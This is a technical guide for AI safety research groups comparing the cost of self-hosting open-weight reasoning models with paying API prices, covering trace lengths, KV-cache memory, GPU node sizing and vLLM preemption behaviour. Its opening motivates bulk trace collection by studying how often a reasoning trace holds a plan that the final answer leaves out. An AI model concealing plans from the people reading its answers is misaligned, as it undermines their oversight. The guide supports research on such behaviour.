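# Self-hosting open-weight reasoning models or paying API prices: costs and choices for AI safety research groups

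## The two options and the work a reasoning model does

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it gives an answer. For a hard problem, the trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens, which are the units of text that a model reads and writes, often words or parts of words. AI safety researchers collect traces in bulk. For instance, they may want to estimate how often a trace contains a plan that the final answer leaves out, which requires many samples.

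A group can get reasoning traces by self-hosting, or running a model on GPUs (the processors that do nearly all of the model's arithmetic) that it rents, owns or borrows. It can also send prompts to a company's API and pay per token, at prices quoted per million tokens. A rented GPU costs the same per hour whether it produces ten tokens a second or ten thousand, so a group that rents pays even when the hardware is idle, while an API customer pays nothing between requests.

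Self-hosting requires an open-weight model, which is a model whose trained parameters (weights) the developer publishes for others to download and run under a licence. Closed models such as Anthropic's Claude run only on machines that the developer or its cloud partners control. Groups can also pay to use an open-weight model through an API. The developer often sells access through a first-party API, and other companies, called third-party hosts, run the same weights and sell access by the token.

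### From prompt to trace

Downloaded weights need an inference engine, software that loads them onto GPUs, queues incoming requests and returns the output. In *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on vLLM and SGLang, which they describe as the most widely adopted open-source engines. The model card for Qwen3.8-27B, from Alibaba's Qwen family, gives the whole procedure in two commands, one that starts an SGLang server and one that sends it a prompt at a local address. Both vLLM and SGLang accept requests in the format of OpenAI's API, so experiment code can stay almost unchanged between the two options. In a June 2026 example, AIBrix, an open-source project that builds software for self-hosted models, changes little in the standard OpenAI client code beyond the server's address.

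The engine handles each request in two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces the first output token. In decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, each computed from all the tokens before it, until it emits an end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides a reasoning model's output into "reason" tokens and the "answer" tokens that follow, and decode generates both in the same way.

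Prefill and decode strain different parts of the GPU. During prefill, one pass through the weights processes hundreds of prompt tokens, so arithmetic is the limit. A decode step for a single request reads the weights from memory to produce just one token, leaving most of the GPU's arithmetic capacity unused. Engines therefore decode many requests together as a batch, so that they share each read of the weights. With continuous batching, the engine updates the batch at every token, replacing finished requests with waiting ones. The engine also stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache, which grows with every token of every trace in the batch.

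Batching raises the machine's total output but does not speed up any one trace, because the tokens in a trace are generated one after another. *Making Preemption Productive in Long-Output LLM Serving* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of about 38 milliseconds per output token on a vLLM-based server under heavy load. At that pace, a 17,000-token trace takes nearly eleven minutes.

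### How long traces run

Shi and colleagues also measured the output length of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemini 3 Pro. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school pupils, the models' mean output ranged from 1,657 to 13,733 tokens. On two conversational datasets, the means ranged from 314 to 2,173 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B is an ordinary language model rather than a reasoning model, which helps explain why the two ranges overlap slightly.

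Harder problems produce much longer traces. Shi and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, 399 olympiad-level problems and let it run until it stopped or reached the generation limit. The median output was 17,089 tokens, and 213 outputs exceeded 16,384. The outputs totaled 7,279,811 tokens, or about 18,200 per problem. Thirty requests hit the limit, so the mean would have been higher without it. On 880 programming tasks, the same model's output totals work out to about 10,300 tokens per task. Recorded calls from coding agents had only 107 output tokens each, so an agent's log is long because it contains many calls.

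Length limits deserve attention before a large job starts. In another of their workloads, 1,000 AIME requests to Llama-3.1-8B, 413 outputs hit the limit and accounted for 96% of all output tokens. Those outputs averaged roughly 40,800 tokens each, compared with about 1,060 for the rest. A group that budgeted from the typical request would have underestimated the total by a factor of about sixteen, and most of its spending would have gone to outputs that were cut off.

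Evidence from real users is older. Xiang and colleagues analysed 14 million requests that Alibaba's cloud service received in one week for DeepSeek-R1, the 671-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. Its outputs were markedly longer and more variable than those of the non-reasoning models on the same service, and the reasoning averaged up to four times the length of the answer. The ratio of reasoning length to answer length clustered around two values, which Xiang and colleagues attribute to the model reasoning sometimes towards a fuller answer and sometimes towards a more concise one. Models and user habits have both changed since, so the shape of this distribution is a better guide than the lengths themselves. A pilot of a few hundred prompts is cheap and gives a group a better basis for its budget than an average from someone else's workload.

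Much of the spread comes from differences in problem difficulty. Li and colleagues compared reasoning models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with ordinary models of the same size on school arithmetic, mixed mathematics, AIME problems and a science quiz. Running time depended strongly on dataset difficulty for the reasoning models but hardly at all for the ordinary ones. Within a batch, a few hard requests kept running long after the rest had finished, which lowered throughput. The experiment somewhat exaggerates this effect because it sent each new batch only after the previous one was complete. A group that keeps its queue full would see the slowdown mainly at the end of a job.

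Users can also choose shorter traces. Li and colleagues found that a budget of 4,096 to 8,192 tokens gave good enough accuracy on most of their datasets, although the models they tested date from early 2025. Newer models have a setting for this. Qwen3.8-27B reasons by default and has a parameter that adjusts the depth of reasoning, while Mistral Large 4 has low, medium and high modes. In a safety study, this setting is part of the experimental design because a shorter trace may leave out the behaviour being studied.

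### Three comparisons that people confuse

Arguments about whether self-hosting is cheaper often go wrong because the two sides have different purchases in mind.

*The same weights, self-hosted or bought.* Cost per token is a fair measure here because the model is the same, provided that the host runs the weights at the same numerical precision. AIBrix found in June 2026 that third-party hosts charged about three to four times as much as the developer for identical weights. It argues that self-hosting should be compared with the more expensive hosts. That holds for a group that cannot send its prompts to the developer, but any other group can pay the developer's lower price, and AIBrix has an interest in the answer. The safeguards may also differ. According to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), a Russian news report on Mistral Large 4, the company warns that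 the safeguards on its API do not carry over to self-hosted copies.

Choosing between self-hosting an open model and paying for a closed one changes the model as well as the supplier, so a saving may reflect lower quality. To account for this, AIBrix compares prices only among models with similar scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one number. In June 2026 the best open model it listed, GLM-5.2, scored 51, against 55 for GPT-5.5 and 60 for Claude Fable 5. On 1 December the *Open source* page of the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI carried a newer estimate from Hugging Face, the main distributor of open models, that open models trail the closed frontier by two to five months at a tenth of the cost. No index measures whether a model suits a safety group's research question. If the question is about Claude, for example, the group can't answer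 it with traces from GLM, even if they cost less.

A group can self-host a small open model or pay for API access to a larger one. Self-hosting tends to look best when the model fits on one GPU, as a 27-billion-parameter model does. AIBrix scored Qwen3.6-27B at 37, above the closed Claude Haiku 4.5 at 30 but well below GLM-5.2. A small model may be enough for testing a monitoring method, but probably not for studying what capable systems do.

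Price per token is misleading in both of the comparisons that change the model, because different models use different numbers of tokens on the same task. The relevant measure is the cost of a usable trace. Mistral claims that Large 4 matches the best open model on the Artificial Analysis index with 47% fewer tokens per task. If that is right, Large 4 could cost over 50% more per token and still be cheaper per answer.

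### Models to consider in December 2026

Most large open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token but need all of them in memory. The total number of parameters therefore determines how many GPUs a group needs, while the number used per token mainly affects how fast the model runs.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Licence |
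|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | 27 billion | 27 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | – | – | MIT |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | – | – | MIT |
| Mistral Large 4 | about 1 trillion | – | – |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | Amazon's own, with a limit on resale |

The licence for Qwen3.8-27B comes from hosting company FriendliAI's copy of the model card. The card lists a single parameter count, which is consistent with a model that uses all its weights for every token. The licences for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro come from AIBrix, and the Ergo figures come from ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026). Dashes mark details missing from AIBrix and the Mistral report, which a group should get from the model card before renting anything. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are also out, and their terms need a separate check.

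MIT and Apache 2.0 are permissive licences that allow research, modification and commercial use. Ergo's licence restricts resale by companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue, so it should not affect universities or nonprofits. AIBrix notes that another candidate, MiniMax-M3, restricts commercial use. For some American groups, the country of origin may matter more than the licence. ABC Money reports that the US government is considering limits on the use of Chinese models inside US enterprises, and Amazon has pitched Ergo partly as a domestic alternative. *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026) describes another new entrant, from an Nvidia-backed company.

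A small group would need very different hardware for the models in the top and bottom rows. At 16 bits per parameter, Qwen3.8-27B takes about 54 gigabytes and fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU. At 8 bits, Ergo takes about 1,100 gigabytes, which nearly fills a server with eight 141-gigabyte H200s and leaves little memory for the KV cache.

### The reference job

A cost comparison needs a fixed amount of work. The reference job is 50,000 prompts of 500 tokens, each producing one trace of 17,000 tokens:

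- Input: 50,000 × 500 = 25 million tokens
- Output: 50,000 × 17,000 = 850 million tokens

A group might generate 50,000 traces by running 500 test scenarios 100 times each. The trace length is the olympiad median from Shi and colleagues, rounded down, so this job is at the demanding end of what a safety group would run. The output would be about 515 million tokens if the traces were as long as those from their programming tasks, and 109 million at the highest of their conversational means. These estimates assume that every trace is the same length, but a real job would have some very long traces among many shorter ones.

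Output makes up 97% of the tokens in this job, whereas many published cost comparisons describe jobs that are mostly input. AIBrix's example extracts data from documents, with 800 tokens in and 150 out per request, so 84% of its tokens are input that the GPU can process in parallel. A cost per million tokens from a job like that will be far too low for long traces, where almost all the work is decoding.

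## How long reasoning traces fill GPU memory

The weights take up a fixed amount of GPU memory, and the KV cache of every unfinished trace must fit in the rest. That space limits the batch size, and therefore how many traces can share each read of the weights.

### The cache for one token

Attention lets a model draw on earlier tokens when it produces a new one. In each layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each a list of numbers. It scores the newest token's query against the keys of the earlier tokens, then averages their values, weighted by those scores. *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems* (Pan and Li, 2025) describes the stored keys and values as two matrices that gain a row at every step. The model uses each query only once, so the engine doesn't keep it.

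Each layer runs several of these comparisons side by side, in what are called attention heads. A KV head is a set of keys and values that one or more of these heads use. For ordinary attention, one token's share of the cache is:

2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per element

The 2 covers the key and the value, and the head dimension is how many numbers each of them contains. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers and eight KV heads of dimension 128. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, that gives:

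2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 bytes, or 256 KiB

A single word of a reasoning trace can take up a quarter of a megabyte of GPU memory. Shi and colleagues give the cache size per token, in KiB (1,024 bytes), for four models with 16-bit caches. Multiplying that size by 17,089 tokens, the median length of their olympiad traces, gives the size of a whole trace.

| Model | Cache per token | One 17,089-token trace |
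|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128 KiB | 2.1 GiB |
| Qwen3-32B | 256 KiB | 4.2 GiB |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 504 KiB | 8.2 GiB |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.6 KiB | 1.1 GiB |

Parameter count does not reliably predict cache size. Llama-3.1-405B has about fifty times as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B but needs only four times as much cache, because both have eight KV heads and the larger model has about four times as many layers. DeepSeek-R1, the largest of the four models, has the smallest cache because it uses a different kind of attention.

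### How many traces fit on a GPU

A Qwen3-32B trace of 17,089 tokens takes 4.48 gigabytes (4.2 GiB). The weights take about 65.6 gigabytes at 16 bits, if the model has 32.8 billion parameters. An engine can't use the whole card, so suppose that 90% of its memory is available for weights and cache:

- H100 with 80 gigabytes: 72 − 65.6 = 6.4 gigabytes free, enough for one trace
- H200 with 141 gigabytes: 126.9 − 65.6 = 61.3 gigabytes free, enough for 13 traces

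The H200 has 1.8 times the memory of the H100 but nearly ten times the room for traces, because the model's weights take up the same amount of memory on both cards. The H100's free memory holds about 24,400 tokens, so a trace longer than that, counting its prompt, would not fit. Rounding the parameter count to 32 billion would make room for a fourteenth trace on the H200, and the engine's own working memory could reduce the count by one.

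Quantisation, which means storing numbers in fewer bits, can shrink both the model's weights and its cache. Using 8-bit weights frees about 33 gigabytes, however many traces are running, and using an 8-bit cache halves the memory each trace takes up.

| Weights | Cache | Full traces on an H100 | Full traces on an H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16-bit | 1 | 13 |
| 8-bit | 16-bit | 8 | 21 |
| 16-bit | 8-bit | 2 | 27 |
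| 8-bit | 8-bit | 17 | 42 |

On the H100, shrinking the weights is the better first step because they are the main obstacle, and doing so raises the count from one to eight. The H200 already has room to spare after loading the weights, so shrinking the cache gains more. The table leaves out the small amount of space taken by the scale factors that 8-bit formats store alongside the numbers. Either change can alter the model's output, so a group should compare some traces before and after.

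Adding a second GPU also makes room for more traces. If the engine splits one copy of Qwen3-32B across two H100s, the pair has 144 − 65.6 = 78.4 gigabytes free, enough for 17 full traces at 16 bits. If each H100 held its own copy, each would have room for only one full trace.

All these counts are for traces at their full length. Engines allocate cache in small blocks as a trace grows, so a trace that is halfway through uses only half of its final cache. When a group keeps its queue full, new traces start as others finish, so the batch contains traces at every stage. If the traces are of equal length, the average one then holds about half of its final cache, and an H200 could run about 27 at once instead of 13. At the start of a job, however, 27 traces would all begin together and fill the memory when each was halfway done. The engine would then have to preempt some of them, interrupting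 them to free memory for the rest.

Unequal lengths reduce this gain, because a long trace stays in the batch for longer than a short one. In the Llama-3.1-8B workload where 413 of 1,000 outputs hit the length limit, nearly all the traces running at a typical moment are long ones. Weighting each output by the time it spends in the batch gives about 19,700 tokens of cache per running trace, more than twice the roughly 8,700 given by halving the mean output of about 17,500 tokens. This assumes that all traces advance at the same speed. It also ignores differences in length among the cut-off outputs and among the rest, which would raise the figure.

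A count of equal-length traces is therefore a starting point for planning. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, calls it a "derived planning bound" and distinguishes it from the cache capacity that a running engine reports in tokens. A group can start the server briefly to read that capacity, then combine it with the trace lengths from its pilot.

The cache also slows decoding. Each decode step reads the weights once for the whole batch, but it has to read the stored keys and values of each trace separately. With 13 full traces on an H200, one step reads about 58 gigabytes of cache on top of 65.6 gigabytes of weights. A design with a smaller cache can therefore speed up decoding as well as fit more traces in memory.

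### Designs that shrink the cache

Developers have reduced nearly every factor in the formula. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes three savings that multiply together: smaller entries, fewer entries along the sequence, and fewer layers that keep their own entries. Storing each number in fewer bits is a fourth saving.

A model with fewer key-value (KV) heads needs less memory per token. In the original multi-head attention, every query head has its own keys and values. Grouped-query attention lets several query heads share one KV head, and in multi-query attention all of them share a single one. With 64 KV heads instead of eight, Qwen3-32B would need 2 MiB per token, or about 33 GiB for the median olympiad trace. Pan and Li rate multi-query attention better than grouped-query attention on memory but worse on accuracy, which may explain why Qwen and Llama models use eight KV heads rather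 than one.

DeepSeek-R1 uses multi-head latent attention. For each token and layer, it stores one compressed vector that serves for both keys and values across all the heads, along with a short key that encodes the token's position. Together these take 576 numbers per layer, or 68.6 KiB per token over R1's 61 layers. Qwen3-32B stores 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers per token in each layer. R1's cache still grows with each token, but more slowly.

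Some layers use a limited amount of memory, however long the trace gets. A sliding-window layer keeps only the most recent tokens, perhaps 128. A linear-attention layer compresses all earlier tokens into a state of fixed size. Hybrid models combine such layers with some full-attention layers, which can still access any earlier token. If 16 of Qwen3-32B's 64 layers kept full attention and the other 48 used a 128-token window, the full-attention layers would add 64 KiB per token and the windows would take a fixed 25 megabytes. A 17,089-token trace would then take about 1.15 gigabytes instead of 4.48.

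Memory is harder to plan for hybrid models, because the growing and fixed parts have to fit in the same space. vLLM (2026) allocates both from one shared pool, since the best division changes with the number and length of the requests. A group can still use the formula for its own estimate if it counts only the layers with full attention, which are usually listed in the configuration file that comes with the weights.

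**Compression along the sequence.** The models described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combine several savings. In V4 Pro, the design works as follows:

1. A single vector of 512 numbers serves as both key and value, and all the query heads share it.
2. About half of the layers merge the entries of every four tokens into one. DeepSeek calls this Compressed Sparse Attention. Each merged entry is a weighted sum over eight neighbouring tokens, so consecutive entries overlap.
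3. The remaining layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry, in what DeepSeek calls Heavily Compressed Attention.
4. In the four-to-one layers, a small component called an indexer scores the merged entries, and attention reads only the best 1,024. This saves computation but no memory, because the engine must keep all the entries, plus a 128-number key for each so that the indexer can score it.
5. Every layer also keeps the last 128 tokens uncompressed, so that the model can see recent text in full, including tokens it has yet to merge.

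At 16 bits, a four-to-one layer needs (512 + 128) × 2 ÷ 4 = 320 bytes per token, and a 128-to-one layer needs 512 × 2 ÷ 128 = 8 bytes. Thirty of the first kind and 31 of the second need 9,848 bytes, or 9.6 KiB, per token. This matches vLLM's published estimate of 9.62 GiB for a sequence of about a million tokens, compared with 83.9 GiB for the earlier DeepSeek V3.2. In practice, the engine stores the main entries mostly in 8 bits and the indexer's keys in 4, which roughly halves the cache to about 4.8 KiB per token. This is consistent with DeepSeek's comparison, which puts the cache at about 2% of that of a model with eight ordinary KV heads. With 61 layers, such a model would need 244 KiB per token, and 2% of that is 4.9 KiB.

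**Sharing across layers.** V4.1 Flash, which DeepSeek released in September 2026, adds the third saving. The first two of its 40 layers use only sliding windows. Of the other 38, four compute long-range entries, and the rest reuse the entries of an earlier layer. Three of the four store one entry for every two tokens and the last stores one for every token, which makes 3 × ½ + 1 = 2.5 entries per token. At 4 bits per number, a main entry takes 288 bytes including its scale factors. An indexer key takes 68 bytes if there is one scale byte for every 32 numbers. The total is 2.5 × (288 + 68) = 890 bytes per token, which matches the figure DeepSeek reports.

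| Model | Cache per token | One 17,089-token trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (16-bit cache) | 68.6 KiB | 1,145 MiB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 4.8 KiB | about 80 MiB |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | about 3.5 KiB | about 58 MiB |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.87 KiB | 14.5 MiB |

The figure for V4 Flash comes from DeepSeek's statement that V4.1 Flash needs roughly a quarter as much memory. All three V4 rows leave out the sliding windows and small buffers, whose size per trace is fixed. In V4.1 Flash, the windows add about 2.6 megabytes, which is negligible in a long trace but more than the rest of the cache in a short reply.

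DeepSeek reports that 4-bit storage reduced quality only marginally and that V4.1 Flash outperforms V4 Flash overall. These results come from DeepSeek's own tests. Because the model was trained with a 4-bit cache, they provide little evidence about the effects of compressing the cache of a model such as Qwen3-32B after training.

### Mixture-of-experts models save computation but not weight memory

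Because the cache is so small, the weights become the main problem. The DeepSeek models above are all mixture-of-experts models. Each layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one large one, and a gate chooses a few of them for each token. V4 Pro has 384 experts in each layer and uses six of them for each token, plus one that processes every token, so it uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, or about 3%, to produce a token.

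The engine still has to hold every expert in GPU memory, because the gate selects experts separately for each token at each layer. A large batch uses most of them at once. If the gate selected evenly, a batch of 100 traces would use about 1 − (1 − 6/384)¹⁰⁰ = 79% of a layer's experts at every step. Keeping the unused ones in ordinary computer memory would therefore require constant transfers over a much slower connection.

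V4.1 Flash needs a lot of memory even though it does relatively little computation per token. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* recipe lists 8 billion active parameters for each prompt token and 16 billion for each output token. Qwen3-32B uses about twice as many for each output token. But V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in Engram, a set of lookup tables for short runs of tokens, so its weights won't fit on any single GPU discussed here.

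### The smallest node for V4 Pro

A node is one server, usually with four or eight GPUs. V4 Pro's experts are stored in a 4-bit format. If all 1.6 trillion parameters were, they would take 800 gigabytes. Some parts use higher precision, so the download is larger, though published sizes disagree. NVIDIA gives about 865 gigabytes for the original release, and its recipe for the August version lists about 832 GiB (893 gigabytes). vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* recipe lists about 960 gigabytes.

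Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes in total, which is too little by any of these figures. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes. Using 90% of that, or 1,015 gigabytes, leaves between 55 and 150 gigabytes for the cache. Both companies' recipes include this node. NVIDIA's allows the full context of about a million tokens, while vLLM's limits it to 800,000 because each GPU keeps its own copy of the parameters outside the experts.

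Even the lower limit leaves room for many reasoning traces. If each GPU can hold one sequence of 800,000 tokens, it can hold about 46 full olympiad traces, or roughly 370 across the node. Four GPUs with 288 gigabytes each, such as AMD's MI355X, should also have enough memory for the weights, but vLLM's recipe for that card uses eight, so a group that wanted to use four would have to test that setup itself.

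### The smallest node for V4.1 Flash

The Engram tables use 8-bit numbers. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* (2026) reports that they take up 189 GiB (203 gigabytes) and can be stored in either GPU memory or the server's ordinary memory, since each decode step reads only a few rows.

The size of the main network has to be estimated. It needs 300 to 330 gigabytes if it takes as many bytes per parameter as V4 Pro, and at least 552 if it uses 8 bits throughout. In an LMSYS test on four GB300 GPUs, moving the Engram tables out of GPU memory increased the room for the cache by 36%, with comparable decoding speed. If 90% of each GPU's 288 gigabytes is usable, the gain would be about 39% for the smaller estimate and about 72% for the larger one, so the main network probably uses close to 4 bits per parameter.

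| Node | Usable at 90% | V4 Pro | V4.1 Flash, tables on GPUs | V4.1 Flash, tables in server memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights to hold | – | 865–960 GB | about 500–535 GB | about 300–330 GB |
| 4 × H100 | 288 GB | no | no | no |
| 4 × H200 | 508 GB | no | too tight | yes |
| 8 × H100 | 576 GB | no | yes, with little room | yes |
| 8 × H200 | 1,015 GB | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 × 288 GB | 1,037 GB | on paper | yes | yes |

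By this estimate, four H200s are the smallest of these H100 and H200 nodes that could run V4.1 Flash, if the server also has more than 200 gigabytes of spare ordinary memory for the tables. LMSYS ran its tests on four GB300s and eight H200s, so those are safer choices for a group without an engineer.

Four H200s would have about 180 gigabytes left for the cache. Each full trace takes 17 to 18 megabytes, including the sliding windows, so roughly 10,000 would fit, or about 2,500 if the engine keeps a copy of the cache on every GPU. The GPUs' speed would limit the batch long before memory did. Qwen3-32B is limited by memory instead. It loads on a single GPU, but an H200 has room for only 13 full traces. Before renting a node for V4.1 Flash, a group should add up the file sizes in the model's repository to replace the estimate with an exact figure.

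## What vLLM does when memory runs out

A job can start with plenty of free GPU memory and run out within minutes, because every trace in the batch keeps growing. vLLM then interrupts some traces so the others can continue, and an interrupted trace may wait a long time before it resumes.

### The serving loop

vLLM goes through the same steps for every token:

1. Each running request that has filled its last block of cache memory gets a new one.
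2. If no block is free, the engine preempts a running request and reclaims its memory.
3. If memory is left over, the engine admits waiting requests, by default in order of arrival, and processes their prompts.
4. The model runs once and adds a token to every request in the batch.
5. Finished requests leave the batch, and their blocks become free.

Li and colleagues trace this continuous batching to Orca, an earlier serving system. Before Orca, engines kept a batch together until its longest request finished. Suppose a batch has 12 traces of 10,000 tokens and one of 40,000. The GPU has to run 40,000 decode steps, enough for 13 × 40,000 = 520,000 tokens, but it produces only 160,000. With continuous batching, new requests take the 12 places when the shorter traces finish.

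vLLM manages memory with PagedAttention, which stores keys and values in blocks of a fixed number of tokens, 16 in Shi and colleagues' setup. A trace's blocks can sit anywhere in GPU memory, and a table records their order. For Qwen3-32B, a 16-token block takes 4 MiB, so a trace of 17,089 tokens needs 1,069 blocks and wastes less than 4 MiB in the last one. An engine without paging would have to reserve space for the longest output it allows. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, that would be 8.6 gigabytes per trace, and an H200 would have room for seven traces instead of 13.

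Prefix caching lets a new request reuse blocks from an earlier one. If both requests begin with exactly the same tokens and the earlier blocks are still in memory, the engine skips that part of the prefill. API companies offer the same saving through lower prices for cached input. Prefix caching does little for the reference job, even though each of the 500 prompts appears 100 times, because input makes up only 3% of the tokens and prefill takes less GPU time per token than generation.

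The saving is much larger when the shared text is long. A study might cut one trace off at token 10,000 and sample 100 continuations from there. With Qwen3-32B, the shared part takes 2.6 gigabytes. Prefix caching stores it once, whereas 100 separate copies would take 262 gigabytes.

### Recomputing or offloading a preempted trace

To resume a preempted trace, the engine must restore its keys and values. In recomputation, it discards the cache but keeps the text, then runs prefill over the prompt and everything the model had written when the trace resumes. In offloading, it copies the cache to the server's main memory and copies it back when the trace resumes.

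Offloading is much faster than recomputation for a long trace. Shi and colleagues assume that a GPU does 12,500 arithmetic operations in the time its link to ordinary memory moves one byte. Rebuilding the cache of the median olympiad trace takes about 2 × 32.8 billion × 17,089 = 1.1 × 10¹⁵ operations, and the link could move 90 gigabytes in that time. Copying the cache out and back moves only 9 gigabytes. At the roughly 50 gigabytes a second they measured, offloading takes 0.2 seconds and recomputation takes 1.8 seconds. The estimate leaves out the operations for attention, which grow with the square of the trace's length, so the true gap is wider.

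Both times are short compared with the wait for space. While a preempted trace is off the GPU, the remaining traces keep growing and fill the memory it freed. In a small experiment on 50 programming tasks, Shi and colleagues found that waiting for the scheduler took up at least 98% of the time between a preemption and the next new token. When the trace returns, the engine may soon preempt it again. One request paused for 21.5 seconds, produced 28 tokens, and paused for another 26.3 seconds. Shi and colleagues call this pattern KV thrashing.

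### Stalls that last for minutes

The main experiment used the 399 olympiad-level problems with a median output of 17,089 tokens. Eight H200s ran four copies of Qwen3-32B, each split across two GPUs. Requests arrived at about four per second, so all of them had arrived within about 100 seconds, much as they would if a research group submitted its whole job at once. Every system had to generate the same number of tokens for each problem, so the experiment compares speed but not answer quality.

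With 100 requests per pair of H200s, memory was bound to run out. If 90% of each card's memory is usable, a pair has about 188 gigabytes left after the weights, enough to cache 718,000 tokens. That is about 7,200 tokens per request, less than half the median length.

| | vLLM, recomputing | vLLM with LMCache | SGLang with HiCache | Stint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per second | 4,100 | 4,023 | 3,092 | 4,592 |
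| Requests with a pause over one minute | 23.2% | 23.3% | 21.2% | 0% |
| Requests with a pause over five minutes | 15.9% | 16.2% | 15.5% | 0% |
| Longest pause | 808 s | 840 s | 658 s | 49 s |
| Median of each request's longest pause | 0.24 s | 0.62 s | 2.31 s | 29.9 s |
| 99th-percentile time per token | 104.5 ms | 107.1 ms | 93.8 ms | 51.5 ms |
| Peak server memory | 328 GiB | 1,131 GiB | 1,134 GiB | 1,357 GiB |

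The existing systems LMCache and HiCache keep cache in ordinary memory. Neither raised throughput here, even though copying the cache is faster than rebuilding it. This fits the finding that the scheduler causes most of the delay. The HiCache figures also reflect differences between SGLang and vLLM.

A five-minute pause in one trace does no harm to an overnight job unless it makes the request exceed a time limit. Under ordinary vLLM, the slowest 1% of requests took more than 26 minutes to complete. A script with a 20-minute limit would discard those traces and have to generate them again. It would also discard long traces more often than short ones, which would bias the sample. A limit of an hour or more is safer for overnight jobs.

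### How Stint shortens the stalls

Stint is Shi and colleagues' own system, built on vLLM 0.9.2. It changes what happens to a trace from preemption to return:

1. A small predictor reads the model's internal activations and estimates how much of the output is complete. If a trace has 1,000 tokens and looks half finished, about 1,000 remain. Stint refreshes the estimate every 64 tokens or so and preempts the trace with the most left to generate.
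2. It saves the trace's cache in ordinary memory. An offloaded cache has stopped growing, so Stint can reserve exactly the space it needs, in one piece where possible, and copy it in bulk. If there is no room, it falls back on recomputation.
3. Once a trace has gone five seconds without a new token, it becomes eligible for priority. The scheduler picks the one that has waited longest and, if necessary, preempts others to make room.
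4. The returning trace keeps its place on the GPU until it has produced 64 new tokens or finished. Reloading old cache does not count towards the 64.

Throughput was 12.0% higher than with recomputation in the same engine, and the 99th-percentile time per token was 50.7% lower. The whole job finished 10.7% sooner.

 

Part of the gain comes from avoiding rebuilds. Ordinary vLLM preempted requests 510 times per run, and at 1.8 GPU-seconds each, the rebuilds would take roughly 6% of GPU time. Shi and colleagues attribute the rest of the improvement mainly to fuller batches, because stalled traces no longer finish last on a nearly empty machine. They did not test the components one at a time on this workload, so the split is uncertain. In smaller tests, preempting traces based on predicted length lowered throughput by 7 to 8% compared with preempting whichever trace held the most memory.

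Stint pauses traces more often than ordinary vLLM, with 1,376 preemptions per run. About 72% of requests paused for more than ten seconds, and 74% finished later than they did under recomputation, although the median delay was only 5%. The server also needed 1,357 GiB of ordinary memory at peak, about four times as much as with recomputation.

The throughput gain depends on very long outputs, so 12% is close to the best case for bulk work. Throughput fell by 0.45% on AIME problems and rose by 3.64% on programming tasks. In some high-load summarisation tests, where outputs were short, Stint was about 20% slower than recomputation.

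### Slow last requests and swings in memory use

When the queue empties at the end of a job, only a few long traces are still running, but the rent for the whole machine stays the same. Li and colleagues call these traces stragglers.

A group can shorten this tail by first submitting the scenarios that produce long traces, so that short traces fill the gaps at the end. If it samples each scenario 100 times, it will know from its pilot which scenarios those are. Running several experiments through one queue also helps, because the tail then occurs once instead of once per experiment. A group that rents several servers can shut down each one when it has no requests left.

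Li and colleagues also found that cache usage usually stayed below 3% with ordinary models but swung between 3% and 70% in extreme cases with reasoning models. The swings occur because the cache builds up over a long trace and the engine frees it all when the trace ends. They sent requests in separate batches, which exaggerates the swings. When requests instead arrived in irregular bursts, usage stayed close to 100% for long periods and new requests had to queue.

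Memory use a few minutes into a job is therefore a poor guide to the peak, even when the server looks idle. A pilot should run until the first traces have finished and others have replaced them.

### Settings for long traces

A group can change most of the important behavior through vLLM's ordinary options. Option names and defaults vary between versions, so the table describes them by what they do.

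| Setting | Benefit for long traces | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of running requests | A lower cap reduces preemption | Requests start later, and too low a cap leaves memory empty |
| Share of GPU memory the engine may use | A higher share leaves more room for cache | Less margin before the engine runs out of memory and fails |
| Maximum length | A lower limit stops a few traces from filling the cache | It cuts off the longest traces |
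| Cache precision | An 8-bit cache holds twice as many tokens as a 16-bit one | Outputs can change |
| Weight precision | Smaller weights leave more room for cache | Outputs can change, and some formats run slowly |
| GPUs per copy of the model | More GPUs leave more room after the weights | The GPUs spend time exchanging data |
| Prefix caching | The engine skips repeated work on shared text | Small models may slow down |
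| Speculative decoding | Individual requests may finish sooner | Throughput may fall |

The cap on running requests is the first setting to adjust. Shi and colleagues tested a limit of 64 per copy of the model on AIME and programming problems. Requests waited about four minutes on average for their first token, compared with less than a tenth of a second under Stint. Once started, they ran with fewer slow spells than under Stint, although Stint's total throughput was higher. The wait would annoy an interactive user but makes no difference to a batch job. A cap also needs no extra software or memory.

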